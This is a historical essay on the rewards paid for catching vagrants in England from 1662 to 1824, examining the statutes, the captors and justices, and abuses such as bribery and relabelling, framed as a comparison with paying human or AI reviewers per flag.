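# Rewards for Catching Vagrants in Georgian England and What They Suggest about Paying Reviewers per Flag

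## Who caught vagrants, who judged them, and what a flag is

In March 1821 George Chetwynd, the member of parliament for Stafford, told the House of Commons that constables had bribed people to commit acts of vagrancy in order to collect the reward for arresting them. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he took the charge from a committee's report on the police of London. English law had offered money for catching vagrants since 1662. His is an early complaint about paying a finder for each offender found, a form of pay that is still in use. Today the finder may be a person who checks posts for a website, or an AI model that a company trains by rewarding it for each fault it reports. How far the English case applies to these modern ones depends a good deal on who did what in it, and England's system for dealing with vagrants was unusual.

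### Parish, settlement and pass

The parish was a church district that also served as the smallest unit of local government, and it looked after its own poor. Collinge and Falcini (2022), in *Providing for the Poor*, trace this arrangement to the late sixteenth century, when the law required every parish to appoint an overseer of the poor. The overseer paid for relief (cash, rent, clothing, fuel) from a local tax on the rental value of buildings. Parishes did not want to pay for each other's poor, and from 1662 they could send any newcomer who seemed likely to ask for help back to the parish where he or she had a legal settlement.

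A settlement was a claim on a particular parish. Legitimate children took their parents' settlement, illegitimate children usually took the parish of their birth, and a wife took her husband's, so a widow might have to move to a parish she had never seen. People could also gain a new settlement, for instance by serving an apprenticeship, working a full year for one master or renting a house worth £10 a year. Parishes fought over settlements in court. By 1793, the most popular handbook for magistrates had 282 pages on the settlement of paupers.

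Vagrants travelled home by a separate route. A magistrate questioned the vagrant about birth, apprenticeship and service, worked out the place of settlement, and issued a pass, the document for sending the vagrant there from county to county. Hitchcock (2013), in *The London Vagrancy Crisis of the 1780s*, describes one such journey. In March 1784 William Jenkins was on his way from Gloucester to St Marylebone, and had probably passed through the hands of three or four contractors, whom the counties paid to move vagrants. On the last morning he rode in a covered cart with clean straw. The driver stopped at Staines, where Jenkins had some purl (a spiced beer) and a halfpenny roll before he climbed back in and died on the bench.

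Paupers and vagrants were often the same sort of people, but the bill went to different places. A parish paid to remove a pauper, whereas from 1700 the county paid to remove a vagrant, and the parish at the other end had no right of appeal against a vagrant's removal. Hitchcock's chapter in the volume by Collinge and Falcini gives the case of Elizabeth Malbon of Wednesbury in Staffordshire. He can see no obvious reason why the parish treated her as a vagrant, except that doing so moved the cost to the county. (She stayed in Wednesbury anyway, and the parish went on supporting her.)

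### The three classes of vagrant

The Vagrancy Act of 1744, which was in force for most of the period, divided vagrants into three classes. The jurist William Blackstone lists the penalties in *Blackstone's Commentaries*. Idle and disorderly persons faced a month in a house of correction, a local prison where the keeper set petty offenders to hard labour such as beating hemp. Rogues and vagabonds faced whipping and up to six months there, and incorrigible rogues faced whipping and up to two years. An incorrigible rogue who escaped could be transported to a colony for seven years.

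The idle and disorderly were mostly local people who begged in their own parish, refused to work for the usual wages, or threatened to leave their families for the parish to support. An incorrigible rogue was someone who had resisted arrest, broken out of prison or gone on wandering after punishment. The category between these two was much broader. London Lives' *Vagrancy*, a page on a history site about eighteenth-century London, reproduces the list. It includes people who collected alms by pretending to have lost their goods in a fire, fencers, men who travelled with a bear, minstrels, jugglers, unlicensed pedlars, fortune tellers, people "pretending to be Gypsies", and men who ran away from their wives and children. It also includes anyone wandering abroad and sleeping in an alehouse, a barn or the open air, and "not giving a good account of themselves". Parliament kept adding to the list,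 including people caught with housebreaking tools from 1783 and people who ran unlicensed lotteries from 1787.

There is little sign that constables bothered much with strolling players or Gypsies. The open-ended entries mattered more, because a constable could fit almost any poor stranger into them. Hitchcock calls the legal definition "woolly beyond understanding", and people who had to apply it at the time also found it unclear. Chetwynd counted 48 statutes on the subject and reported that two senior judges had found the 1744 Act very hard to follow. When his reforming bill came up in 1822, a Mr Hurst told the Commons that after fifty years as a lawyer and magistrate he still could not define a peace officer's duties under the vagrant laws. Hansard records that, in the same debate, a supporter of the bill promised a clause to protect Mr Punch's shows, because the bill as it stood would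 have banned puppet shows.

The three classes also didn't predict very well how people were treated. In *Policing the Poor in Eighteenth-Century London*, Rogers found from gaol records that magistrates sometimes gave local prostitutes and alehouse rowdies longer terms than rogues and vagabonds, although the law ranked the latter as the worse offenders. Magistrates knew the local troublemakers but knew next to nothing about destitute strangers, whom they often just held until the next cart left.

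### Who made the arrest and who decided

Constables caught most vagrants. Each parish or town had petty constables, local men chosen by the jury of a manorial court or, failing that, appointed by two magistrates. In the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, Blackstone wrote that constables had very large powers to arrest, imprison and break open houses. Considering what sort of men usually held the office, he added, it was perhaps as well that they did not know how large their powers were. Watchmen acted as the constables' deputies at night. In Middlesex, the county around the City of London, beadles (minor parish officers who kept order in the streets) also arrested vagrants. Private persons could arrest them too.

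From here on, "capture" means an arrest of this kind, in which the alleged vagrant is brought before a magistrate, and "reward" means the sum the captor might receive for it.

Overseers of the poor had a different job. They set and collected the poor rate, relieved people who could not work and, at least in theory, found work for people who could. Two magistrates appointed them each year around Easter from among the substantial householders. Their duties included searching barns for vagrants, though the diarist Thomas Turner recorded doing it only once, over a weekend in February 1758. But the reward was for captors, mainly constables and beadles, according to Rogers. An overseer's interest lay in keeping down what his parish spent on relief. The constable, not the parish overseer, is therefore the right comparison for modern reviewers, because his income could rise with the number of people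 he brought in.

The justice of the peace, called the magistrate in earlier paragraphs, decided what happened to a vagrant. He held a commission from the king, had to have property worth £100 a year, and could deal with a vagrant without another justice present. In the City of London, the Lord Mayor or the aldermen did this work. The justice heard the vagrant's story, chose between whipping, the house of correction and a quick departure by pass, and had a say in whether the captor got any money.

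The examination served mainly to find out where the vagrant had a settlement, as London Lives notes, so it was not much of a test of whether the constable had caught the right person. The vagrant's manners also counted. The City Marshal, who directed the City's constables, explained in 1815 that vagrants who were "insolent, or reprobate, or foul-mouthed" could expect little leniency.

### Whom they caught

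Rogers counted the surviving vagrancy examinations and passes for Middlesex and the City between 1747 and 1798, and found that women outnumbered men in virtually every year he studied. The ratio was three to one in 1757, 1758 and 1777, and about two to one in most other years. His count leaves out the idle and disorderly, most of whom were prostitutes, so a fuller one would probably show a higher proportion of women. Popular literature, by contrast, portrayed the vagrant as a sturdy male impostor.

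Many of these women were servants between jobs. Sarah Hancock came to London from Warminster in 1775, worked in several households within a year, lost her last place and ended up sleeping in outhouses and barns, which made her a vagrant under the statute. Up to a third of the women in the 1760s and early 1770s were widows, and at least a third of the widows were still of child-bearing age. In some years up to a fifth of the women had husbands who had left them, often for the army or navy and not always by choice. Officers took up Letitia Coleman in St Giles in 1757 with three children, aged four years, two years and two months. She said that the navy had pressed her husband three months before and that she had begged in the streets since. The men were generally older. In some years 40 per cent or more were over fifty. These were worn-out soldiers and sailors, and weavers and shoemakers from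 overcrowded trades.

Rogers thinks the imbalance mostly reflects who was destitute, since men could find more kinds of work and could enlist if everything else failed. But he allows that constables' habits added to it. Arresting a beggar in the street tended to draw an angry crowd, and officers avoided arrests that looked likely to end in a fight. Some men also got away by posing as discharged servicemen. So the records partly reflect who was easy to arrest.

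The proportion of women also seems to have fallen over time. The Middlesex contractor's lists of the people he carted away agree with Rogers for the late 1770s: Hitchcock found 77 women among 108 adults in the winter of 1777–78. By early 1784 women were only 40 per cent. The American war had stopped the transportation of convicts, rioters had burned down Newgate prison in 1780, and Hitchcock suspects that magistrates had begun to treat as vagrants some men whom the courts would earlier have tried for felony. Collinge and Falcini's figures show that men made up 53 per cent of the adults on the contractor's lists from 1777 to 1786. Men were 72 per cent of the people whom Sussex magistrates punished for vagrancy in 1820–23. Rogers's own records still show about two women to every man in 1783 and in the 1790s, so the sources do not quite agree. His finding that women were the majority is safest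 as a statement about London before 1780, because the people classed as vagrants after that seem to have been a rather different group.

### Flags, checks and ten posts

The modern counterpart of a capture is a flag, a reviewer's report that an item breaks a rule. The item might be a post on a website, a parked car or a line of computer code. The reviewers considered here are labellers and moderators who sort content for a living, members of the public who report violations they come across, and AI models that review the output of people or of other AI models. In each case there may then be a check, in which somebody else decides whether the flag is good and whether to pay for it, as the justice did with the constable's prisoner.

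A small example gives the remaining terms. Suppose a reviewer reads ten posts, and three of them really break the rule. The base rate, meaning the share of all items that break the rule, is three in ten, or 30 per cent. The reviewer flags four posts, and two of those four are real violations. Two numbers then describe the work:

- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent.
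- Recall is the share of real violations that get flagged: 2 out of 3, or about 67 per cent.

A reviewer can easily raise either number by letting the other fall. A reviewer who flags all ten posts catches every violation, so recall is 100 per cent, but precision drops to 30 per cent, the base rate. A reviewer who flags only the most blatant post has perfect precision but a recall of one in three.

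Suppose a second person then checks the four flags, accepting the two correct ones and, by mistake, one of the wrong ones. An upheld flag is one that the second person accepts, rightly or wrongly, so there are three. The reviewer's success rate measured by upheld flags is 75 per cent, but the true precision is 50 per cent. A reviewer paid for each upheld flag would collect three rewards. The check does not reveal the violation that the reviewer missed, because the second person never opens the six unflagged posts.

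In 1821 a Mr Harbord, seconding Chetwynd's motion, told the Commons that the eighteen officers for detecting vagrants in the parish of St George, Hanover Square, had caught 23 in the past year. Six officers of the Mendicity Society, a London charity that campaigned against begging, had caught 273 in the same parish while covering other parishes too. Harbord took the gap as proof that the law was deficient. The parish officers may have been idle and let most vagrants go by, which would mean their recall was low. The Society's men may also have been arresting people whom the parish officers would have left alone with good reason, which would mean the Society's precision was low. We can't tell which from the number of captures without some idea of how many vagrants there were.

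For vagrants, that number is hard even to define. A careful reader who knows the rule can say which three of the ten posts break it. But whether Sarah Hancock had given "a good account" of herself depended on the justice's judgment, and another justice on another day might have let her go.

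## What the law paid for, from 1662 to 1824

The justice who judged a suspected vagrant's account of herself usually also decided whether her captor received a reward. Parliament first set a reward in 1662, in the same Act that let parishes send poor newcomers back to their place of settlement. The reward remained two shillings for more than eighty years. Both the amount and the source of the money changed over time.

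### 1662: the careless constable pays

Before 1662, two Acts, from the last years of Elizabeth I and the first year of James I, fined a constable if a vagrant passed through his parish and he failed to make an arrest. In *An Act for the better Releife of the Poore of this Kingdom* (1662, full text on British History Online), Parliament conceded that nobody was properly carrying out those older Acts. It blamed this on "want of some encouragement" for people who caught vagrants.

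Under section 16, a captor who took a vagrant before a justice could be rewarded with two shillings. The justice could issue a signed and sealed order requiring payment from the constable of a parish that the vagrant had already passed through "unapprehended". Suppose a beggar walks through two parishes without being seized, and a baker catches him in a third. The justice can order the constable of one of the first two parishes (the Act doesn't specify which) to pay the baker two shillings. If the constable refuses, the justice can make him pay the whole fine under the law of James I. The baker then gets his two shillings out of the fine, plus something for his lost time.

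Constables could levy a parish rate to recover what they spent on feeding and moving vagrants. The list of recoverable costs does not include the two shillings, so the careless constable presumably paid it himself.

The rule was stricter when the vagrant had crossed a county boundary. The captor then took a certificate from a justice in his own county to a justice in the county the vagrant had come from, and the Act "required" the second justice to issue the order. A constable who still refused to obey it could lose up to ten shillings to the captor. Rogers describes the rewards as discretionary throughout their history, and the 1662 text supports him for the ordinary case, but not quite for vagrants who had crossed a county boundary.

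Section 16 let "any person or persons" claim the two shillings, although *Rural History*'s editorial *Poverty and Mobility in England, 1600–1850* describes the money as a reward for arrests by constables. Constables could also claim, and were well placed to, because most wandering beggars who reached a parish had already come through another parish. The captor had only to arrest the vagrant and bring them before a justice, and was paid whether or not the vagrant was punished.

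One merit of this scheme was that the person who paid had a reason to object. A constable who bribed a man to beg would have had to bill a neighbouring constable, who would probably have asked exactly when the beggar had come through.

The law gave much less protection to people whom captors seized by mistake. If somebody sued a captor over an arrest under the Act and lost, the captor could recover triple damages, which must have deterred most labourers with a grievance. Constables faced fines for missing vagrants (low recall, in modern terms), but Parliament set no fine for arresting the wrong person (low precision).

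Parliament meant the Act to be temporary, lasting until 29 May 1665 and then to the end of the first session of the next Parliament. According to London Lives, the two-shilling reward was offered from 1662 until 1744, so later Parliaments must have kept renewing or re-enacting the Act.

### 1700: a reward for reporting the constable

In 1700 Parliament went back to fines, and this time it paid people to bring the cases. *An Act for the more effectuall Punishment of Vagrants*, reproduced on British History Online, fined a constable twenty shillings for neglecting to arrest a vagrant. A quarter went to the informer and the rest to the poor of the parish. A single justice could decide the case on the oath of one witness.

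An informer could therefore make five shillings by reporting a lazy constable, two and a half times the reward for catching a vagrant. A constable who was unsure about a poor stranger had both the reward and the fine as reasons to arrest her, and the Act gave him no financial reason to leave her alone. If he had a one in ten chance of being fined twenty shillings for letting her go, the fine would cost him two shillings on average, as much as the reward for a capture. The fine may not have been collected often, given that Parliament had complained in 1662 about fines that did not work.

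The Act of 1700, which moved the cost of removing vagrants to the county, also created a county-paid allowance for constables. A constable who took vagrants to the house of correction or the next county now got a certificate from the justice, who wrote on the back a "reasonable and sufficient Allowance" for the constable's trouble and expense. The certificate recorded how many people he had moved and whether they went by cart, on horseback or on foot. Unlike the reward, the allowance was pay for work, but a constable could claim more of it by moving more vagrants.

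Middlesex constables claimed a mileage allowance of this kind until 1757, when, according to London Lives, the county handed the job to a contractor, James Sturges Adams, for ten pounds a month plus sixpence a day for each vagrant's keep.

### One Act with two dates and two numbers

The next important statute is known as both the Vagrancy Act of 1713 and the Vagrancy Act of 1714, and lawyers cite it as both 12 Anne c. 23 and 13 Anne c. 26. Queen Anne gave her assent on 9 July 1714, the last day of a session that had opened on 16 February. Until 1793 an Act counted as law from the first day of its session, and because the English year then began on 25 March, people at the time dated that February to 1713.

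The Act is cited as both 12 Anne c. 23 and 13 Anne c. 26. Lawyers identified an Act by the year of the monarch's reign and a chapter number, the "c." in the citation. This session began in the twelfth year of Anne's reign and ended in the thirteenth. The original printing, *Act for reducing the laws relating to rogues, vagabonds, sturdy beggars*, has a Latin heading that means "in the twelfth year of Queen Anne", whereas *The Statutes of the Realm*, a nineteenth-century official collection, puts the Act under the thirteenth. The chapter number is 26 in that collection, instead of 23, because it also counts three local Acts, for a chapel in Yarmouth, a road in Wiltshire and navigation on the River Nene, which an older edition had numbered separately as private Acts.

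The Act combined the existing vagrancy laws and widened the definition of a vagrant. People sometimes trace the reward to 1713, probably because they mistake this consolidating Act for the one that introduced it. In 1740 Parliament replaced the Act with another (sometimes dated 1739, again because of when the session opened). Neither Rogers nor London Lives reports any change to the two-shilling reward under either Act.

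Punishment did change. Rogers writes that the 1713 Act let the justice choose whether to whip a vagrant or send him to a house of correction before his journey home, and that the 1740 Act set maximum sentences for three classes of vagrant. According to London Lives, the 1713 Act already contained the three classes. Either way, they were in place by 1744, when Parliament set different rewards for catching them.

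### 1744: five shillings or ten

The Vagrancy Act of 1744 raised the reward sharply, though secondary accounts differ slightly on the new rates. London Lives gives five shillings for arresting an idle and disorderly person, and ten for a wandering rogue or vagabond "actually brought to punishment". Rogers writes that the reward rose from two shillings to "five, even ten shillings", which sounds more like a range with ten at the top.

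If London Lives is right, captors got the larger sum only when the justice also classed the prisoner as a rogue and vagabond and then punished him. Requiring punishment could have cost captors a good deal of money, since justices often just sent vagrants home. It might help explain why Middlesex justices granted a reward in only about a fifth of cases. But a short stay in the house of correction may well have counted as punishment, and most vagrants served one before they were sent home.

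Captors also had an interest in how the justice classed their prisoners, because the class set the reward. A woman who begged in her own parish was idle and disorderly, which brought five shillings, but if she begged in the next parish she was a rogue and vagabond, which brought ten. "Relabelling" in this report means moving a case into the category that brings more money, with no change in the facts. Here the parish had the same interest as the captor, because the county paid for removing a vagrant. The obstacle was the justice's examination, in which he had to ask about the prisoner's settlement anyway, but he had few ways to check a stranger's answers. Hansard records Chetwynd telling the Commons in March 1821 of people who had sworn to 18 or 20 different settlements at one time or another.

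Private persons could still claim under the new rates. In February 1749, as London Lives records, the Common Council of the City of London decided to publicise the rewards and urged constables and private citizens to prosecute the "great numbers of beggars rogues and vagabonds" in the streets. To collect the reward, a captor needed an order signed by a justice, and Middlesex prosecuted George Graham for forging such a signature.

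Ten shillings was a large sum for one arrest. Chetwynd said in 1821 that a poor labourer could earn no more than 12 or 15 shillings for a full week's work. On a six-day week, ten shillings was therefore four or five days' pay, and five shillings was at least two. He was contrasting the honest labourer with the pampered vagrant, so he had some reason to pick a low wage. But money wages rose considerably during the long wars with France, so the reward was probably worth more days of work in 1744 than in 1821.

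Justices do not seem to have felt bound by the new figures. In the late 1750s the Middlesex bench warned its members against a "too liberal distribution" of rewards, and according to Rogers it even recommended going back to two shillings. The bench evidently thought that justices could choose the amount, or at least pay less than the statute allowed.

Rogers takes the cost of arresting vagrants from returns that overseers made to Parliament in 1787, and thinks it was "hardly crippling". In those returns the repression of vagrancy, together with the militia, the gaols and the houses of correction, came to 5.5 per cent of poor-law expenditure in Middlesex and 6.6 per cent in Westminster. So at some point after 1662 local taxpayers had taken over paying the rewards from careless constables. This was fairer to constables, who could hardly watch every lane, but it removed the only person who had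 his own money at stake in disputing a capture. After that, only the justice could refuse a captor his ten shillings, and the justice was spending taxpayers' money.

### 1792: more punishment, same reward

Nobody credits the Vagrancy Act of 1792 with changing the amount of the reward either. Parliament wanted justices to punish vagrants more uniformly, and it made whipping compulsory for men. If the ten shillings depended on punishment, as in London Lives's version of the 1744 rule, more captures may have earned the reward once justices had to whip every male rogue and vagabond. Neither Rogers nor London Lives draws this connection.

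According to Rogers, Parliament also classed suspected felons as vagrants from 1752, and night poachers and people who pilfered along the Thames from 1799. The reward it had introduced for catching beggars thus became part of a code that covered a good part of petty crime.

### What the reformers wanted

When Chetwynd asked the Commons for a committee on the vagrant laws in March 1821, he condemned giving any rewards at all. The idea was not new, since Parliament had ended the far larger £40 rewards for convicting serious felons three years earlier. But he spent most of his speech on the cost of moving vagrants around the country.

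Chetwynd began with the county rates, which fell mainly on farmers because the courts had decided that money lent on mortgage or invested in government funds was not liable. The London magistrate Patrick Colquhoun estimated that passing vagrants had cost £15,000 in 1806. By 1820 the cost was £58,605, according to a return to the House, and Chetwynd thought the full cost was close to £100,000. Colquhoun's figure came from a book and the 1820 figure from an official return, so some of the fourfold rise may be a difference in counting. But independent evidence indicates that the numbers had been growing for decades. The Middlesex contractor claimed to have carried an average of 1,245 vagrants a year in the mid-1770s and 1,982 in the early 1780s.

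Parliament itself had added to the number of people travelling by pass. vLex's *Vagrancy Act 1824* recites a power from 1792 that let judges and justices give passes home to discharged convicts and, if they asked, to people who had been acquitted.

Chetwynd's examples of fraud also came largely from the passing system. Some vagrants, he said, committed an act of vagrancy so that the county would carry them to a supposed settlement, then swore to a different one and set off again. A vagrant travelling with a family from London to York drew £1 18s. a week, more than twice what Chetwynd allowed the labourer. Stepney had received 25 people in one year because magistrates wrongly believed that anyone born at sea belonged to that parish.

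Chetwynd's best case was a constable near Birmingham who had to pass several hundred paupers a year, many of them Irish. The constable had an allowance of £1 10s. for each, paid the Manchester waggoner five shillings to take them, and kept the other 25 shillings. On two hundred paupers that would have come to £250. The most he could have got for catching a vagrant was ten shillings, and then only if a justice agreed. If Chetwynd had the story right, a dishonest constable could make much more from transport than from arrests, which would explain why the rewards took second place.

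The committee produced a bill within three months. According to Hansard, Chetwynd told the House on 15 June 1821 that the bill's "main object" was to prevent the removal of vagrants. Magistrates would give relief to people who were merely destitute and imprison real offenders, who would work and keep part of their earnings. The bill did not change a separate 1819 law for sending Irish and Scottish paupers home.

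It did not become law that year, and Chetwynd returned with a bill in March 1822. In Hansard's report of the second reading, members complain about expense, the confusion of the law and the threat to Punch shows, but none mentions rewards.

The Act passed in 1822. According to Hansard, Edward Littleton, a fellow Staffordshire member, said on Chetwynd's behalf two years later that it had saved the counties £100,000 a year. That figure cannot be exact, because Chetwynd had given the same round number as the entire cost, and the Irish and Scottish removals were meant to continue. In the same speech Littleton asked for a return of what the counties had actually spent since 1820.

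### Whether Parliament abolished the reward

Chetwynd contradicted himself when he described the reward clause in June 1821. He said that it would "abolish the present system of rewards", but also that magistrates would in future decide the amount and apportionment of "such reward", which meant that rewards would continue. In March he had objected to paying any at all, so his aim had narrowed by June.

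For the law as Parliament passed it, the main authority is Rogers. He cites clause 5 of the 1822 Act (3 Geo. IV c. 40) for the point that no statute obliged magistrates to pay automatically, and he regards the clause as a clarification of a discretion they had always had. Chetwynd lends this some support, because he assured the Commons in 1822 that his bill contained no provision that was not already in existing laws. (He can't have meant that as a full account of a bill that was supposed to end most removals.)

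Together, his 1821 description and Rogers's citation suggest that the Act of 1822 replaced the fixed rewards of five and ten shillings with whatever sum, if any, each justice thought right, so "abolition" is the wrong word for the change. The practical effect may have been small, at least in Middlesex, where justices already refused most captors a reward and had once discussed cutting the rate.

The rewards probably did not end until 1824. The Act of 1822 was due to expire on 1 September that year, and in June Parliament replaced it with a new Vagrancy Act. The new Act repealed all earlier provisions about idle and disorderly persons, rogues and vagabonds, and other vagrants in England, including the old reward clauses.

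The new Act also removed the distinction between begging inside and outside one's own parish, on which the higher reward had depended. Ordinary begging in any public place now made a person idle and disorderly, and carried up to a month's hard labour. People who slept in barns or in the open were still rogues and vagabonds, but only if they had no visible means of support and could not give a good account of themselves. A justice could convict someone of being idle and disorderly only if he had seen the offence himself, the person confessed, or at least one credible witness gave evidence on oath, and the rule did not bar the captor from being that witness.

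Private persons kept their power of arrest, and the modern official copy of the *Vagrancy Act 1824* still has a section headed "Any person may apprehend offenders". Prosecutors and witnesses could also still be paid. Under the Irish Statute Book's copy of the Act, the county treasurer paid them for their expenses and their "trouble and loss of time" on the order of quarter sessions, the county court that the justices held four times a year.

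This was compensation for the work of prosecuting, so a man who bribed someone to beg would mostly have got back what the case had cost him, though a generous bench could perhaps have read "trouble" broadly. Before collecting anything, the claimant had to pay the clerk of the peace two shillings for writing out the order.

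## What went wrong with the vagrancy rewards, and how often

The best-known complaint about the rewards, which Chetwynd took to the Commons in 1821, was that constables bribed poor people to beg and then arrested them. This was probably not the most common abuse. Constables also arrested people Parliament can hardly have meant the vagrancy laws to cover, and parishes passed off paupers as vagrants to save money. Abolishing the reward would have removed the motive for bribery but done much less to stop the other abuses.

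### People the law was not aimed at

Over-capture means catching people whom a rule was not aimed at but whom its wording covers, so the captor doesn't have to lie. London Lives notes that the vagrancy laws covered even people who threatened to desert their families, so almost anyone without property or position was at risk of prosecution. Rogers found the case of Sarah Gardiner in the Middlesex papers for 1757. After a year in London, she was lying in an open ditch in the fields at Hammersmith, almost starved and with venereal disease. Although she needed a hospital, she fitted the statute well enough because she was in the open air and could not give a good account of herself.

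In a much worse case, the magistrate Thomas De Veil organised a general search for vagrants in Westminster on 15 July 1742, and officers arrested 24 women, all beggars or prostitutes. Six of them died because the holding cell in the watch-house of St Martin in the Fields was so overcrowded. The Old Bailey found the keeper, William Bird, guilty of murder by wilful neglect. At the two shillings then offered per vagrant, the officers could have earned at most £2 8s. for the 24 arrests, and they would presumably have gone out without a reward because a magistrate had sent them.

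So over-capture could happen with no help from the reward. What a reward adds is a reason for the captor to use the full width of the definition, and with a definition as wide as this one the justice could seldom tell him that he had got it wrong. Sometimes the objection came from further down the line. In the 1780s Henry Adams, the Middlesex contractor, complained that people whom the City of London sent him "do not appear to be Objects of the Vagrants Laws". Many were dangerously ill, and some died in his hands, as Hitchcock records. (Adams had also been asking the county for more money, so he had reasons of his own to object to his passengers.)

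### Paupers under another name

A captor could collect ten shillings instead of five by getting a prisoner classed differently. Parishes relabelled people on a larger scale, and for a different reason. The county paid for removing vagrants, so a parish saved money whenever it got a pauper classed as a vagrant. According to London Lives, Parliament did not intend this.

The evidence that parishes did this often is circumstantial but fairly good. Rogers compared the people in a sample of pauper examinations from three London parishes with the vagrants and found little difference, except that most of the vagrants came from outside the London area. In December 1775 the Middlesex bench warned local authorities that it would not pass outsiders as vagrants if they had applied for poor relief, which suggests that some parishes had been trying this. In 1815 St Paul, Covent Garden, spent over £4,000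 on maintaining its poor and only £16 on removal orders and related lawsuits. Rogers finds figures like this suspiciously low. But a parish could also have kept its removal costs down by supporting its outsiders where they were, and at the start of the century nearly a quarter of the people on relief in London did come from other parishes.

The reward had little to do with any of this. The parish gained by avoiding a bill, and it would have gained just as much if Parliament had never offered the constable ten shillings. In 1824 Parliament ended the rewards and, at least on paper, the passing of vagrants, and it was the second change that took away the parishes' motive.

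### Bribing people to beg

In a staged capture, the captor causes or invents the offence to collect the reward. If the person he catches has agreed to it, usually for a share of the reward or some other benefit, the capture is also collusive.

The only evidence for staged captures of vagrants is an extract that Chetwynd read out in March 1821. According to Hansard, the police committee said in it that "many instances were known" of such bribery. The extract probably came from the committee's 1817 report, which Radzinowicz (1953), in *Trading in Police Services*, uses heavily for other abuses. The extract in Hansard includes no constable's name, parish, date or sum of money.

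On 24 May, after his select committee on the vagrant laws had finished its work, Chetwynd proposed abolishing the rewards because officers had "very much abused" the system. According to Hansard, he said that he had already given many instances and would not repeat them. The record of his March speech contains only the one sentence about bribery, though he may have said more, since reporters shortened speeches. His committee had sat since March, but he apparently brought no new case from it.

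It is also unclear whether the people who took the bribes were partners or victims. They may have accepted a shilling to beg, knowing that they would spend the next week locked up, or accepted it from a stranger to hold out a hat and only then discovered that he was a constable. The word "bribed" suggests that they knew, but neither Rogers nor London Lives gives a case of a constable and a beggar dividing a reward.

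Anyone who accepted the constable's offer was probably out of work. Chetwynd said in May that a magistrate had to commit a vagrant for at least seven days, which he thought no punishment at all, and men also risked a whipping. A labourer earning 12 shillings a week would have lost more in wages during those seven days than the constable's entire reward. Someone without work was often legally a vagrant already because he had nowhere to sleep, in which case the constable was paying him to commit a different kind of vagrancy.

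Two guesses might explain why a constable would bribe a prisoner he could simply have seized. The first is that begging in the street was easier to prove than a failure to give a good account of oneself. The second is that a willing prisoner was unlikely to shout for help, and officers feared the crowds that gathered when beggars did.

Police officers of the time could claim an allowance for attending a trial whether or not the court convicted, and Radzinowicz reports that they commonly stretched the evidence just far enough to get a case past the grand jury. Benjamin Linsey, a London constable, said that officers talked about this as a tradesman would talk about his business. Occasionally two officers agreed that one would bring in the other as a witness so that both could claim expenses. These were felony cases, and the money was an allowance, not a reward for an arrest, but the habit makes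 the sentence that Chetwynd read out easier to believe.

### Vagrants who wanted to be caught

Some people sought arrest without being bribed. According to London Lives, paupers sometimes did so at the end of the season to get their journey home paid for. In 1786 a committee of Lancashire and Cheshire magistrates complained about Irish labourers who came over for the harvest. They thought groups commonly gave all their wages to one or two companions to carry home, while the rest, now without money, begged until they were arrested and travelled at public expense. The committee had an obvious grievance, since both counties lay on the route to Ireland, but Hitchcock found that about 45 per cent of the vagrants on the Middlesex contractor's list for January 1785 were going back to Ireland.

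Others wanted a doctor. From 1783 Adams was forbidden to carry anyone whose life the journey might endanger, and the City had to look after sick vagrants until they were fit to travel. By the 1790s it was spending an average of £756 a year on them at St Bartholomew's Hospital and up to £1,057 at St Thomas's. Hitchcock thinks the poor learned to use this arrangement. He writes that an arrest for vagrancy "required a certain wilfulness", since people could usually avoid one by acting humbly and watching for constables. In 1790 three vagrants told Middlesex justices that somebody had advised them to ask the Lord Mayor for passes, and that they had got them as a matter of course.

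The harvester who begged so that a constable would arrest him wanted the ride, not a share of the reward, and the constable may not have known this. The capture was therefore not collusive, even if the constable collected ten shillings for it. The man had in fact begged, so a justice who asked only about that would have been both obliged and right to uphold the capture.

Constables also made money from the journey itself. The constable near Birmingham who sent his paupers off cheaply with a waggoner was cheating on a transport allowance, and he would have made the same profit without a reward for arrests. Radzinowicz describes similar bills from constables all over the country, who charged twice for one service or claimed for journeys they never made.

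Chetwynd gave the oddest example in May 1821. A man who travelled with a monkey was due to go from the North Riding of Yorkshire to Scotland on eightpence a day, and complained that this would not keep them both. The justice's clerk, who had enjoyed the monkey's tricks, made out a second pass for the monkey in the name of John Strange. The public therefore paid to remove the monkey as a vagrant, but nobody appears to have claimed a reward for catching it.

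### Was there a trade in vagrants?

Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who wrote a long history of English local government, argued that the rewards had produced nothing but a trade in vagrants, in which innocent people were at the mercy of corrupt officers and private bounty hunters. Their evidence came from the parliamentary inquiries of the early nineteenth century, including the select committees on begging and vagrancy that sat in 1815 and 1821. Rogers summarises their case in order to attack it.

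Rogers distrusts those committees because their members led the witnesses. Samuel Plank, a policeman at the Marlborough Street office, told one of them that most of the vagrants he saw were very distressed. When a member asked whether he thought more were distressed than were impostors, Plank qualified his answer, saying that the same people kept coming back. Roberts argues in *Reshaping the Gift Relationship* that the committee of 1815–16 set out to find support for a conclusion it had already reached. Its chairman, George Rose, dismissed the evidence of the radical Francis Place as irrelevant. The magistrate Nathaniel Conant told the same committee that after thirty years in London he saw fewer beggars than before, but the committee concluded that there were probably considerably more.

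This is a good reason to be careful with what these committees said about beggars, but it does not refute the bribery charge, which Chetwynd took from a committee on the police.

Rogers's main evidence is that captors rarely received a reward for more than 20 per cent of arrests. London Lives gives the same figure for Middlesex through most of the century, though it may well come from him. The reward was ten shillings for a rogue and vagabond and five for an idle and disorderly person, so if one capture in five was rewarded, captors averaged two shillings and one shilling respectively. According to Radzinowicz, a constable at one of the London police offices earned 12 shillings a week in 1792. Ten shillings was nearly a week's wages for him, but the average of two shillings was only a day's. If he paid a man more than two shillings to beg and then arrested him, he would on average have lost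 money.

That argument depends on why the other four captures in five brought nothing. Justices may have refused the reward, or constables may not have asked for it, and Rogers gives both explanations. Suppose that twenty of every hundred captures earned ten shillings each. If constables asked every time, a request had a one in five chance of success, and an arrest was worth two shillings on average. If they asked in only 25 cases, a request had a four in five chance, and an arrest was worth an average of eight shillings to a constable willing to ask, which left plenty for a bribe.

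Rogers thinks that constables often did not press for the money because they feared the public. He quotes a remark from the Webbs' own book, made by William Fielding in 1819, that a constable would sooner give it up than "hazard the consequences of the indignation of the mob". If fear was the main reason, we can learn a good deal about ordinary constables from the 20 per cent figure, but not much about an unscrupulous one, whose prisoner had agreed beforehand to come quietly.

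The one exception to the low figure was 1756–57, when captors received rewards for more than a fifth of arrests. This led the Middlesex bench to warn its members and to seek a return to the two-shilling reward. At that rate, with the usual one-in-five chance of a reward, an arrest would have been worth less than fivepence on average. Some constables, then, did claim more when justices let them, but the bench had noticed by 1757, which suggests that the system had not run out of control.

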